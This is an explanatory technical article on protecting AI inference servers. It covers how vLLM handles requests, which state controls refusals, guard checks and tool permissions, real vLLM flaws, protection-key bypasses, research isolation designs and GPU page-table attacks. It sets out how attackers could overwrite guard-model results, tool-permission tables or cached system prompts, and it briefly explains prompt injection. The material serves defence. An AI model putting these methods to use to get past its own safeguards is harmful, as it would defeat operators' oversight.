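# Hardware isolation of trusted and untrusted data in AI inference systems

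## What an inference system holds in memory and who can attack it

An AI inference system is the hardware and software that run a trained model to answer requests. For a large language model, this usually means servers with CPUs and several accelerators, most often graphics processors (GPUs), and a *serving framework* such as vLLM or SGLang. The serving framework is the program that schedules requests and launches the model's computation on the accelerators. The servers' memory holds *safety-relevant state*, which is data or code that, if altered, would change what the model refuses, what it may do or which checks take place. This state includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the operator's standing instructions and the settings that limit the model's tools. The same memory holds *untrusted input*, which is text, files or tool results from a source the operator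 does not vouch for. Hardware isolation uses features of processors and memory to prevent untrusted input, and the people who send it, from altering safety-relevant state. It also prevents *tenants*, the customers or workloads that share hardware or a serving program, from accessing each other's data.

Encryption alone cannot protect the weights and the prompt while the model runs, because the hardware needs them in readable form to compute an answer, as *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of computing on encrypted data at two to four orders of magnitude, which rules it out for interactive use of a large model. Weights and prompts therefore sit unencrypted in memory during inference, and their protection depends on who can reach that memory.

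### How a machine keeps programs apart

Under *virtual memory*, each program has its own numbering of addresses, and a *page table* maps those virtual addresses to physical memory. The table maps memory in *pages*, fixed-size units of commonly 4 KB on a CPU and up to 2 MB on a GPU, and records whether the program may read, write or execute each page. A circuit in the processor, the *memory management unit* (MMU), checks every access against the table and blocks any that the permissions forbid. The operating system fills in the table. A GPU has its own MMU and page tables, which its driver manages.

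Page tables separate one process (a running program) from another but do little to separate the parts of a single process, because all its code normally runs with the same table and permissions. An image decoder and a scheduler that share a process can therefore overwrite each other's data.

Devices such as GPUs and network cards can also read and write main memory through *direct memory access* (DMA), which bypasses the CPU and its MMU. The *IOMMU* checks these accesses instead, limiting which pages each device can reach.

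A *hypervisor* runs several virtual machines, called guests, on one physical machine, each with its own operating system. It keeps a second set of page tables beneath the guests' own, so a guest can rearrange its own memory but cannot reach another guest's.

These mechanisms protect programs from each other but not from whoever writes the tables. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) addresses this gap with hardware that should prevent the operating system or hypervisor outside it from reading or altering its memory. The hardware also disables debugging features such as breakpoints inside the TEE. A *confidential virtual machine*, as in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine. In *attestation*, the hardware uses its own key to sign a statement identifying the software loaded into the TEE, and a customer can check the statement before sending anything secret.

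### One request from arrival to answer

The open-source framework vLLM runs three kinds of process, according to its *Architecture Overview*: an API server that handles network traffic, an engine core that handles scheduling, and one worker for each GPU. A typical server with four GPUs therefore runs six processes. Other engines have a similar layout. AMD's ATOM, according to its *ATOM architecture guide*, also has a separate engine core between the user-facing interface and the GPU workers.

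Much of the safety-relevant state is in place before any request arrives. Each worker has loaded its share of the weights into GPU memory, along with *kernels* (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), the small GPU programs that carry out matrix multiplications and other steps. To save time at start-up, vLLM keeps compiled kernels in a cache directory on disk. *Security*, the project's guidance for operators, states that vLLM loads these files without any cryptographic check and that some of the file formats can contain executable code. Anyone who can write to that directory can therefore put code into the serving process.

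A request then reaches the API server as an HTTP message. The server's memory now contains the sender's text and files alongside the configured access key, the chat template and the libraries that decode images and audio. The sender chooses every byte of the message, including those the decoders parse.

The API server next turns text into *tokens*, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The *chat template* joins the *system prompt* (the operator's standing instructions) to the user's message and marks whose turn it is. From then on, the operator's instructions and the user's text form one sequence of integers, distinguished by markers and positions but not by page permissions. This is why a model can follow instructions planted in untrusted input, a problem known as prompt injection.

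The engine core receives the tokens over a socket and puts the request in a queue. It keeps the request's settings, such as how randomly to choose words and which tokens end the answer. It also keeps the *block table*, which lists the pieces of GPU memory that belong to each request. Users supply many of the settings, but the engine core writes the block table itself, and users have no legitimate way to change it.

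The scheduler groups requests from several users into a batch, and the workers copy the tokens and a version of the block table to the GPU, normally by DMA. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Here is a GIFT* that the CPU rarely touches the content of user data after this. The CPU decides where data goes and which kernels run, and the GPU processes the data.

During *prefill*, the first phase on the GPU, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. It stores key and value vectors for each token in the *KV cache* and reads them again whenever it generates a later token. Shi and colleagues give the cache's size as about 400 KB per token for OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters, so a system prompt of 1,000 tokens fills about 400 MB.

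To avoid recomputing those 400 MB for every user, vLLM's prefix caching reuses KV cache blocks across requests that begin with the same text. Any such request can share the blocks unless it carries a special value called a salt. One cached copy of the operator's instructions, in the form the model uses, may therefore serve every user on the machine. If someone changed that copy, every request that reused it would run under altered instructions, while the text of the system prompt in CPU memory would still look correct.

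*Decoding* then generates the output one token at a time. The GPU reads the weights and the KV cache, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, applies the request's settings to the scores and picks a token. Then it appends the new token's keys and values to the cache. The worker controls which kernels run and which memory addresses they receive. When GPU memory runs short, the framework can move KV cache blocks to main memory, and some deployments send them to other machines over a network. vLLM does not encrypt that traffic by default, so operators have to put the machines on an isolated network.

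The API server turns the tokens back into text and streams it to the user, as hungchun0201 describes in *Life of a Request in vLLM V1*. Many operators first check the text with fixed rules or a *guard model*, a second model that classifies text as acceptable or not. The guard model's result is stored in memory, where a program reads it before releasing the answer. An attacker who can change that value, or make the program skip the check, can get text released even if the guard model correctly rejects it.

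Sometimes the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as search the web or run a program. The framework or the surrounding application checks whether the tool is permitted and then runs it. In vLLM, one such permission list is an environment variable that names the built-in tools a request may ask for. vLLM's demonstration Python tool runs model-written code in a Docker container that has no network isolation by default. The code may therefore reach internal services, including PyTorch's channel for communication between machines, which accepts connections without checking who makes them. The tool's result goes back into the prompt as new untrusted input, and the model runs again.

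### The state that needs protection

The table lists the safety-relevant state from this walk-through. It also includes logs, which don't affect an answer but let the operator find out what happened.

| State | Usual location | Effect of a hostile change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | GPU memory; files in storage before loading | Different behaviour on every request, refusals included |
| Guard-model weights and thresholds | GPU memory, often on another server | Forbidden text passes the check |
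| System prompt | CPU memory of the application or API server | New standing instructions |
| Cached keys and values of the system prompt | GPU memory, at times main memory | New instructions wherever requests reuse the blocks |
| Chat template | Model files; API server memory | User text can pose as the operator's |
| GPU code | GPU memory; compile cache on disk | Some other computation replaces the model's |
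| Block table | Engine core memory, with a copy on the GPU | One request reads or overwrites another's KV cache |
| Sampling and stop settings | Engine core memory and GPU buffers | Forced or suppressed tokens, missing stops |
| Tool permissions | Environment variables, application memory | Actions the operator ruled out |
| Logs | CPU memory, then disk or a remote store | No evidence of any of the above |

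An attacker can change some of this state by sending a request to the software that normally writes it. vLLM's HTTP server has an endpoint for updating the model's weights, meant for reinforcement learning. vLLM's developers list it among the endpoints that need no access key even when the operator has set one. Another endpoint loads LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour, but it requires the key and two non-default settings. Page permissions don't prevent misuse of the weight endpoint, because the process that writes the weights is supposed to have write access. vLLM's developers recommend putting the server behind a proxy that allows only requests to the endpoints users need.

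Secrecy (also called confidentiality) means that outsiders cannot read data, and integrity means that they cannot change it. System prompts need integrity more than secrecy. Users often manage to extract them, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises developers to treat them as configuration that others may recover and to keep secrets out of them. An operator could publish a system prompt in full and lose little, but if a stranger edited it, the published text would no longer describe the running system. Similarly, the weights of an open-weight model are not secret, since anyone can download them, but an attacker could still tamper with the copy an operator runs.

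Work on protected inference tends to emphasise secrecy over integrity. Forough and colleagues list system prompts and weights under the security goal of "model confidentiality" and the KV cache under "memory confidentiality", though they have separate goals for the integrity of execution and of tool calls. Shi and colleagues exclude the integrity of the model's answers from their threat model because they assume users will notice seriously degraded output. That assumption is reasonable for a user whose private data is at stake, but much weaker for safety-relevant state. A person who has disabled a model's refusals gets the output they wanted and has no reason to complain, and other users may never ask a question that would expose the change.

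### Five attackers

A guarantee of isolation always holds against someone in particular, and five attackers cover most of the cases in the literature.

The weakest attacker can only supply *hostile input through the normal interface*, such as a prompt, an uploaded image, or a web page that the system later retrieves. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the user who sends prompts separately from the outsider who plants text in documents and emails. The two are much the same for memory protection, since neither can initially run code on the server.

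*A hostile tenant* uses the service as a paying customer might, and sharing a server, a cache or a GPU with the victim can be enough for an attack. vLLM lets clients label an image with an identifier they choose, and if two clients use the same identifier for different images, both get results for whichever image arrived first. A tenant who guesses or obtains a victim's identifier can therefore receive output derived from the victim's image. If the tenant's image arrives first, the victim gets results for that image instead. Tenants who are allowed to run their own GPU code on a shared accelerator are more dangerous than those who can only send requests.

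*A compromised serving process* is a framework under an attacker's control. The attacker's code runs with the process's permissions, so the MMU lets it write to any memory the process can write to. Shi and colleagues used a known flaw in vLLM to gain this control and made the framework answer one user with another user's name. vLLM's division into several processes limits the damage only somewhat. In deployments that use Ray, a system for running programs across many machines, vLLM treats the whole cluster as a single trust domain, so anyone who can run code anywhere in it is trusted as much as the API server.

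*A hostile host administrator or hypervisor* controls the page tables. The attacker may be a cloud provider's employee or an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that this attacker completely controls every machine and network outside the TEE. Without a TEE, the attacker can read weights and conversations directly, or use DMA to access GPU memory. Some administrators don't need these techniques because their job already lets them edit the system prompt or deployment settings. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend approval workflows and separation of duties to guard against such administrators.

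*A person with physical access* can attach probes to the wires between processor and memory, or attempt a cold-boot attack by cutting the power and reading the data that remains in the memory chips before it fades. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND asks for trusted execution environments (TEEs) that withstand physical attacks at the top two levels.

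Someone who tampers with a model file or software library before the server loads it does not need a separate, sixth category. Any malicious code in the file starts with the powers of a compromised serving process. If the file contains altered weights, isolation will protect them just as it would have protected the original ones.

### Flaws in serving software

Hostile input is common and can readily lead to a compromised serving process. Shi and colleagues counted lines of code and CVEs (publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities) for vLLM and five other components of AI systems. vLLM had 146,000 lines and 31 CVEs. PyTorch, the machine-learning library it runs on, had 2.4 million lines and 18 CVEs, and the Transformers library had 615,000 lines and 4 CVEs. These three total about 3.2 million lines, and vLLM imports 244 dynamic libraries. vLLM also changes quickly, with about 7,500 commits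 in one year.

The CVE counts are a poor way to compare the safety of components. TensorFlow, which is comparable to PyTorch and somewhat smaller, had 439 CVEs, about 24 times as many as PyTorch. The gap probably has more to do with how hard people looked for vulnerabilities and which ones they chose to register than with the quality of the code. The count for vLLM has also kept growing. The *Vllm* page on the aggregator vuln.today listed 113 entries in late October 2026, though it may select entries differently from Shi and colleagues.

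Individual flaws are more informative because they show what an attacker gains. *CVE-2026-22778*, a February 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how an attacker could use an image to take control of a server running vLLM. An invalid image made vLLM return an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses so that attackers can't predict them, and this leak cut the number of guesses from four billion to about eight. A second bug, in the decoder for JPEG 2000 images, then allowed the attacker to run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, which describes the trigger as a crafted video address, rates the flaw critical because the attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until it was fixed in 0.14.1.

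Other entries concern safety-relevant state more directly:

- NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes two model files in vLLM that switched on the execution of code from model repositories even when the operator had explicitly switched it off.
- The access key was no firm barrier either. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, records a way around it that existed from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0.
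- Users who submitted prompts as ready-made numerical vectors could corrupt the server's memory, and possibly run code there, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026).
- vuln.today describes a flaw in the list of stop tokens that a user may send. vLLM used these numbers as positions in a GPU buffer without checking their range, so an out-of-range number usually crashed the engine, and in one configuration it could overwrite neighbouring GPU data.

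The stop-token flaw fits the five attackers least well. An ordinary request containing a wrong integer made the framework's own kernel write to GPU memory where it should not have, so an attacker did not need to take over a process or run any code of their own. The official severity score reflects only the loss of service, and nobody seems to have shown that an attacker could control the overwrite to gain anything more.

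The developers fixed each of these bugs in a later release, so an operator who updates promptly is exposed to fewer of them. Still, a guarantee is weak if it depends on 3.2 million fast-changing lines of code being free of such mistakes. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, and security engineers try to keep it small. Shi and colleagues remove the serving framework from it and rely instead on a separate monitor of 5,600 lines, along with the hardware and, in the basic version of their design, the operating system and hypervisor.

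## Access labels on memory pages in the CPU

Page tables do little to separate the parts of a single process, so a bug in a serving framework's image decoder can corrupt the settings that limit the framework's tools. Several designs therefore label each page, or smaller pieces of memory, and the hardware checks the label against the permissions of the running code.

### How the CPU checks an access

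Suppose a program writes to the virtual address 0x7f302a10 on a machine with 4 KB pages. The last three hexadecimal digits, a10, give the position within the page, since three digits cover 4,096 positions. The remaining digits, 7f302, are the page number, which the MMU looks up in the page table. The entry contains a physical page number and some permission bits. These bits control reading, writing and executing, and whether ordinary programs or only the operating system's kernel can use the page, as ElAtali explains in *Hardware-Assisted Defenses for Data Integrity and Confidentiality* (2025). If the bits allow the write, the MMU appends a10 to the physical page number to form the address where the data is stored.

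If the bits forbid the write, the CPU stops the instruction and passes control to the kernel, an event called a *page fault*. Linux responds to a forbidden access by sending the program a SIGSEGV signal, which ends the program unless it has a handler for it.

The page table is in memory, so each lookup needs several extra reads. The CPU avoids most of them by keeping recently used entries, including their permission bits, in a small cache called the *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB). Checking a page's permissions therefore takes almost no time, but changing them is still slow. The kernel has to edit the table and make the CPU's cores discard their old copies of the entry, or a core could keep using permissions that no longer apply. According to ElAtali, a change can take thousands of cycles.

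### Why components of one process share their permissions

The MMU does not check which function or library issued an instruction, so an image decoder has the same access as the code that authorises tool calls in the same process. A process can request that the kernel make a page read-only, which suits settings that never change after start-up. A decoder that writes to that page by mistake would then cause a fault instead of altering the settings. However, the restriction applies to the whole process. To update data on the page, the process has to make it writable again, and every thread can write to it while it is writable. An attacker who is already running code in the process can also request that the kernel make the page writable.

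Developers could instead give each component its own page table, but every call from one component to another would then have to go through the kernel. Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, in *ERIM* (2019), cite a figure of about one microsecond per switch for an efficient version of this approach, so a program that switches 100,000 times a second would lose nearly 10% of its time. When they used it to isolate the session keys of the web server NGINX, throughput fell by up to 65%. In another approach, *software fault isolation*, a compiler or rewriting tool inserts an address check before the untrusted code's memory accesses. This avoids the kernel but can slow the untrusted code by up to 42%.

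These figures probably overstate the problem for an inference server. Tool permissions may change a few times a day, and even an engine that schedules several hundred batches a second would spend well under 0.1% of its time switching if it switched once per batch. Separating components is harder to justify when they call each other constantly, as in a web server that uses a session key for every piece of traffic.

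### Intel memory protection keys

Intel's *memory protection keys* let a program change its own access to a group of pages without changing the page table. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Protection Keys*, each page table entry has four bits for a key, which allows 16 keys, numbered 0 to 15. A page has key 0 unless the program assigns another. Each CPU core has a 32-bit register called PKRU with two bits for each key. The *access-disable* bit blocks reads and writes to pages with that key, and the *write-disable* bit blocks only writes. For key *k*, the access-disable bit is bit 2*k* and the write-disable bit is bit 2*k* + 1.

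The MMU allows a read or write only if the page's ordinary permissions and the register both allow it. A key can therefore only remove access. On Intel CPUs, keys don't affect instruction fetches, so a program can execute code on a page that it can't read. Arm has a similar feature with three bits per page, which gives eight keys, and its register also controls execution.

Consider a serving process that keeps its tool-permission table on a page of its own. At start-up, the process fills in the table and asks Linux for a key. Linux returns key 1, and the process attaches it to the page with a system call named pkey_mprotect. The page's ordinary permissions remain read and write. The process then sets the write-disable bit for key 1 and leaves all the other bits clear. That bit is bit 3, so the register's value is 2³ = 8, or 0x8 in hexadecimal. The lowest six bits look like this:

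| Bit | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disables | Writes | All access | Writes | All access | Writes | All access |
| Value | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a malformed image makes the decoder write past the end of its buffer and into the table. The page's ordinary permissions allow the write, but the MMU blocks it because the page table entry contains key 1 and bit 3 is set in the register. Linux sends SIGSEGV with the code SEGV_PKERR, which identifies a key violation. The process will probably crash and users will lose service until it restarts, but the table is unchanged. The code that authorises tool calls can still read the table because bit 2 is clear.

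When the operator changes a permission, the process sets the register to 0, writes the new entry and sets the register back to 0x8. None of this involves the kernel. Each thread has its own register value, so a decoder in another thread remains blocked during the update. Every thread therefore needs the restriction, because any thread whose register holds 0 can overwrite the table.

Linux applies the thread's key settings when the kernel accesses memory on the program's behalf, for example to read a file into a buffer. The kernel documentation lists an exception for work the kernel does in its own threads, such as requests through the input/output interface io_uring. Those threads use a default register value, so their access may not match the restrictions the program has set.

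The main weakness is that any code in the process can change the register, because the instruction that writes it, WRPKRU, needs no special privilege. An attacker who can run code in the decoder can set PKRU to 0, add a forbidden tool to the table and then restore PKRU to 0x8, all without causing a CPU fault. The flaw in vLLM's image handling described earlier, CVE-2026-22778, let attackers run code in the decoder, so a protection key alone would not have kept the table safe.

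An attacker who can use a bug to overwrite a return address doesn't need to inject any code. They can make the process jump to the WRPKRU instruction that it uses to update its own PKRU register. Instructions on Intel's x86 processors vary in length and can start at any byte, so the bytes of WRPKRU can also appear by accident inside a longer instruction or across two neighbouring ones. The XRSTOR instruction, which restores saved CPU state, can also load the PKRU register.

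### Defences for protection keys and their limits

ERIM aims to make every one of these instructions useless to an attacker. It divides a process into a trusted component with its own protected memory and an untrusted component that includes everything else. Before memory becomes executable, ERIM inspects it for WRPKRU and XRSTOR. It accepts a WRPKRU only in two situations:

- The next instruction is a fixed entry point of the trusted component, so an attacker who jumps there merely starts the trusted code at its proper beginning.
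- The next instructions check that the new register value keeps the protected memory closed, and end the program if it doesn't.

A similar check must follow every XRSTOR. ERIM replaces accidental occurrences with different instructions that have the same effect. Developers can also configure ERIM to block only writes, which is enough to protect the tool-permission table. The check would then confirm that bit 3 is still set.

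Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues found that changing the register takes 11 to 260 cycles. At 260 cycles, 100,000 changes a second use 1% of a 2.6 GHz processor's cycles. ERIM reduced NGINX's throughput by at most 4.8% while isolating all of NGINX's session keys, and it needs neither a special compiler nor a modified Linux kernel. Hodor, a system that ElAtali describes, leaves the program's code unchanged and uses the processor's debugging registers to stop and check each WRPKRU instruction when it runs. Hodor's overhead ranged from 1.5% to 9.85%.

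However, inspection has to cover all executable memory, including code generated at run time. This is awkward for AI serving because vLLM imports many libraries, all of which need inspection, and machine-learning frameworks often compile new code at start-up or later. If a single library or generated function escapes inspection, an attacker may find a usable WRPKRU instruction there. *LatticeBox* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) describes inspection as particularly fragile for programs that generate code as they run.

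An attacker can also bypass a protection key through the kernel. The attacker might ask the kernel to change the page's permissions or key, as the process did at start-up. ElAtali also cites earlier work that found that some system calls perform privileged operations on memory without considering the caller's keys, so a program can use the kernel to access data it could not reach directly. Protection keys therefore need a filter on system calls as well as on instructions.

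Sixteen keys are too few to give every user's request its own compartment, though they are enough to separate an image decoder from a few kinds of safety-relevant state. Reusing keys is risky because Linux does not remove a freed key from the pages that carry it. If the program later receives the same key for another purpose, the new permissions also apply to the old pages.

### Labels that untrusted code cannot raise

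Protection keys fail against hostile code because the permissions are in a register that the code can write. Some proposed designs derive the permissions from the code's location in memory instead. In ElAtali's *program-counter-based isolation*, each page of code has a source number and every page has a target number. The hardware looks up the two numbers in a small table to decide whether code from that source may read, write or jump to that target. Only the kernel can change the table. A hijacked decoder would have only the decoder's permissions whatever instructions it ran, because the processor would still be fetching those instructions from the decoder's pages.

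Shared libraries complicate this scheme. If the decoder calls a trusted copying function that runs with its own broad permissions, an attacker can use it to overwrite the tool-permission table. To prevent this, ElAtali lets certain pages inherit the caller's source number, which the hardware stores on a protected stack. No processor implements the design yet. ElAtali tested the design's functions in an emulator and estimated its speed by adding equivalent memory operations to Linux's process-switching code, which added about 0.2% overhead on a standard benchmark suite.

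LatticeBox also ties permissions to code pages, but its labels have an order. It stores a ten-bit label in each page table entry, and code may access a page only if the code's label *dominates* the page's label. Label *a* dominates label *b* if *b* has a 1 in every position where *a* has a 1. A label of all zeros therefore dominates every other label, and LatticeBox reserves it for the trusted part of the program. Pages have this label by default, so untrusted code can access only the pages that someone has opened to it.

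With four bits instead of ten, a framework could run an image decoder under the label 0011 and an audio decoder under 1100. Neither label dominates the other, so neither decoder could access the other's memory. Both could exchange data through a page labelled 1111, and neither could access a tool-permission table labelled 0000. With ten bits, 252 labels have exactly five ones and none of them dominates another, so LatticeBox can keep 252 compartments fully separate. It supports fewer compartments if they need to share memory. If every combination of compartments had to share memory, the number of compartments would grow only in proportion to the number of bits.

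The label on a code page sets an upper limit for the code on it. Let *P* be the label the processor is running with and *L* the label of the page that holds the next instruction. The operation ∧ gives the highest label that both of its inputs dominate, and ∨ gives the lowest label that dominates both inputs. An ordinary instruction changes the running label to

*P* ∧ *L*

so a jump into the decoder immediately reduces the processor's permissions to the decoder's level or below. Code can raise its label only with a special instruction, lp_land, which names a requested label *R* and produces

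(*P* ∧ *L*) ∨ (*R* ∧ *L*).

*L* dominates both bracketed terms, so the result cannot exceed *L*. An attacker who filled the decoder's page with lp_land instructions would still have no more than the decoder's permissions, so LatticeBox doesn't need to inspect binaries.

Untrusted code could still try to jump into the middle of a trusted function, just past a security check. LatticeBox prevents this by requiring any jump to more privileged code to land on an lp_land instruction and to come from a call that records the true return address. It also reserves system calls for code with the highest label, so the decoder can't use one to relabel a page.

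Liu and colleagues built a LatticeBox prototype on a programmable chip, using an open-source RISC-V processor at 100 MHz. The processor core needed 0.68% more logic cells and 3.03% more single-bit storage elements. Changing the label took one cycle, compared with about 99 cycles for ERIM and 408 for BULKHEAD, a system that uses Intel's keys inside the kernel. The comparison somewhat favors LatticeBox, because the three measurements come from very different processors and a safe call involves more than changing the label. A LatticeBox round trip that included setting up a new stack and saving and clearing registers took 94 cycles.

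They also used LatticeBox to confine programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable code format that browsers use. The programs ran 0.3% slower on average, while software bounds checks slowed them by nearly 20%. In another test, they confined Linux's IPv6 networking module, and a web server kept about 97% of its throughput. But the module shares many buffers with the rest of the kernel, and identifying them would have required complex program analysis, so the prototype gave the entire kernel heap (the memory the kernel allocates as it runs) a low label that the module could access. The 97% figure was thus measured with looser isolation than the design is meant to provide. A serving framework whose components share many buffers would face the same difficulty.

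LatticeBox relies on the processor, the kernel that assigns the labels, and the trusted functions that untrusted code can call. Liu and colleagues exclude physical attacks, attacks through DMA, denial of service, and most side channels. They claim protection from Spectre variant 1, in which the processor briefly runs the wrong branch of a program and leaves traces of secret data in its caches.

### Labels that survive a compromised kernel

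An attacker who controls the kernel can rewrite page tables, including any labels in them. Loki, a processor design from 2008, stores its labels where the kernel can't change them. As Zeldovich, Kannan and colleagues explain in *Hardware Enforcement of Application Security Policies Using Tagged Memory*, Loki associates a 32-bit tag with every 32-bit word of physical memory. Because the tag belongs to the physical location, a hostile kernel can't avoid it by mapping the same memory at another virtual address.

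For every instruction fetch, read and write, Loki looks up the data's tag in a small cache that lists what the running code may do with data under each tag. If the cache has no entry for the tag or the entry forbids the access, the processor switches to *monitor mode*, which is more privileged than kernel mode. A small program called the security monitor then either adds the missing permission or stops the offending code. The processor turns off the MMU while the monitor runs, since the kernel controls the page tables and might have tampered with them. Only the monitor can change tags and cached permissions.

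In an inference server, a design like this could give the guard model's result its own tag, even if the result shared a page with untrusted text. Every component could read the result, but only the guard model's component could write it. A hijacked kernel running on behalf of another component would have no more access than that component, so it could not change the result. Confidential virtual machines have a related aim, protecting a guest from its hypervisor, but they use encryption and tables that record each page's owner.

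Zeldovich and colleagues tested Loki on a programmable chip running at 65 MHz, using a modified version of HiStar, an operating system built around a small kernel. HiStar normally depends on 11,600 lines of trusted kernel code, but on Loki only the monitor's 5,200 lines had to be trusted. Most benchmarks ran 0% to 4% slower. Loki added 19% to the processor's logic, though the share would be smaller on a larger, modern design.

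A page with word-level tags needs a second page to hold them, so Loki lets a single tag cover a whole page, which adds about 0.1% of storage. Without page-level tags, starting a new program took 55% longer. Between 3% and 65% of pages still needed word-level tags, depending on the workload, mostly because the kernel mixes protected and unprotected fields in the same structures.

The protection has limits once the kernel falls:

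- Two hostile processes that cooperate can pass secrets to each other, for example by freeing odd or even memory pages to signal a 1 or a 0. The kernel is meant to prevent this, so a compromised kernel leaves the channel open.
- A hostile kernel can also refuse to give up the processor, which stops the service without altering any protected data.
- Most device drivers in the prototype are part of the trusted monitor.
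- Zeldovich and colleagues had no formal proof that the monitor was correct and relied on inspecting it by hand.

### Words, pointers and 16-byte granules

Page labels suit data that fills whole pages, such as weights, or data that a developer can move to a page of its own. They can't separate two variables on the same 4 KB page. Two other technologies use smaller units of memory, and both involve pointers, the values a program uses to refer to memory addresses.

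*CHERI* (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) replaces ordinary pointers with *capabilities*. On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes up 128 bits and contains an address, the limits of the memory it can reach and a set of permissions. A separate validity bit shows the capability is genuine. If software alters a capability with ordinary instructions, the hardware clears the bit and the capability stops working. A decoder that holds a capability for a 10,000-byte buffer therefore can't use it to write to byte 10,001, even if an attacker controls the index. Hostile code inside the decoder also can't invent a capability for the tool-permission table. It could reach the table only if the framework had given it a suitable capability or a trusted function acted on its behalf.

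ElAtali notes that such a different architecture is hard to adopt because software and programming habits have to change with it. It can also slow programs down. ElAtali added side-channel protection to a CHERI processor and found that benchmarks ran 23.5% slower than on a processor without CHERI or the protection. The protection added only 1.5% over CHERI alone, so most of the slowdown came from CHERI itself.

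*Arm memory tagging* gives each 16-byte granule of memory a four-bit tag and stores a matching tag in the unused upper bits of the pointer. The processor can raise a fault if the two differ. When a decoder runs past the end of its buffer, it usually reaches memory with a different tag. But there are only 16 possible tags, so a randomly chosen tag has a 1 in 16 chance of matching. Code that runs in the process can also put any tag in a pointer. Memory tagging is good at finding bugs and makes many attacks unreliable, but it can't confine an attacker who already runs code in the process.

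The table compares the mechanisms by what each does against a stray write, hostile code in an untrusted component and a compromised kernel.

| Mechanism | Smallest unit | Stray write | Hostile code in a component | Compromised kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only page | 4 KB page | Blocked | Can ask the kernel to lift the restriction | No protection |
| Protection keys alone | 4 KB page | Blocked | Can rewrite the register | No protection |
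| Protection keys with ERIM | 4 KB page | Blocked | Blocked if inspection and system-call filters have no gaps | No protection |
| LatticeBox | 4 KB page | Blocked | Blocked | No protection |
| Loki | 4-byte word | Blocked | Blocked | Other components' data stays protected |
| CHERI | Memory range of one pointer | Blocked if out of range | Limited to the capabilities it holds | No protection in the usual design |
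| Arm memory tagging | 16-byte granule | Usually blocked | Can choose matching tags | No protection |

Memory tagging and protection keys used alone mainly catch bugs, including bugs that an attacker triggers without gaining control of the program. ERIM, LatticeBox, Loki and CHERI are meant to resist hostile code. Of those four, only ERIM runs on the x86 servers that operators already have, and it relies the most on software checks. LatticeBox and Loki exist only as research prototypes.

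These checks apply only to instructions the CPU executes. DMA writes to main memory from a GPU or network card bypass the PKRU register and LatticeBox's labels, so a faulty or hostile transfer could overwrite the tool-permission table without causing a key violation. The IOMMU has to block the device from accessing the table's page. Zeldovich and colleagues suggest either an IOMMU or a list of the tags each device may access, but their prototype includes neither.

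## GPU memory protection and the bit flips that defeat it

An IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, but the GPU's page tables control access to the GPU's own memory, where an inference system keeps its weights, KV cache and kernels. These tables work much like a CPU's, and the GPU stores them in the same memory chips as the data of the programs they restrict. Since 2025, researchers have found ways for an ordinary GPU program to corrupt data it has no permission to write, including these tables, and in some cases to take over the whole server.

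### One address space per process

On NVIDIA GPUs, each process that runs GPU code has its own *context*, with its own virtual addresses and page tables (Lin, Yan et al., *GPUBreach*, 2026). This separates a guard model from the main model if the two run as separate processes on the same card. As on a CPU, page tables don't separate the parts of a single process, so any kernel in a serving process can read any user's KV cache.

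The driver that manages these tables runs in the host operating system's kernel, and ordinary programs can't edit the tables. The card also has a small management processor that runs NVIDIA's firmware and exchanges messages with the driver through buffers in main memory. A GPU has no administrator account, so Lin and colleagues call GPU code privileged if it can do what the driver can, such as read and write all of the card's memory.

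NVIDIA GPUs since the Turing generation support pages of 4 KB, 64 KB and 2 MB. The driver uses 2 MB pages and merges smaller ones when it can. For the two smaller sizes, the MMU's lookup ends at a 64-bit page-table entry. The lowest eight bits hold flags, and the next 46 hold the *page-frame number*, which is the physical address minus the 12 bits that give the position within a 4 KB page. An entry can therefore point anywhere in a 58-bit physical address space.

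Three of the flags matter here:

- The read-only bit blocks writes to the page.
- The privilege bit reserves the page for privileged accesses.
- The two aperture bits select GPU memory or main memory, where the IOMMU applies if it is on.

A page belongs to a process only because that process's page table points to it. The table entry doesn't record an owner, so anyone who can change the entry can change which pages belong to the process.

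### What tenants share on one card

Under *time-slicing*, the GPU runs one process's kernels for a short period and then switches to another's, while the data of both stays in the card's memory. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (MPS) runs kernels from several processes at the same time. *Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) splits the card's cores and memory into partitions, one per tenant. An operator can also give every tenant a whole card. The table shows what tenants still share under each option and whether the GPUBreach attack, which corrupts page tables, applies.

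| Arrangement | What tenants still share | GPUBreach attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Memory chips, caches and cores (in turn), driver | Demonstrated |
| MPS | Memory chips, caches and cores (at once), driver | Applies, according to its developers |
| MIG | Driver, management processor, link to the host | Untested |
| Whole GPU per tenant | Host driver and main memory, if tenants share a host | No neighbour on the card, but the host is exposed |

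The choice makes little difference when the attacker is a customer who can only send prompts, because all the bit-flip attacks below start with the attacker running their own code on the GPU. It matters more when cloud customers rent part of a card, or when an intruder has taken over a serving process. That intruder already controls the process's weights, and corrupting the page tables would also give them access to the memory of other processes, such as a guard model on the same card.

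### Leftover data and private thread memory

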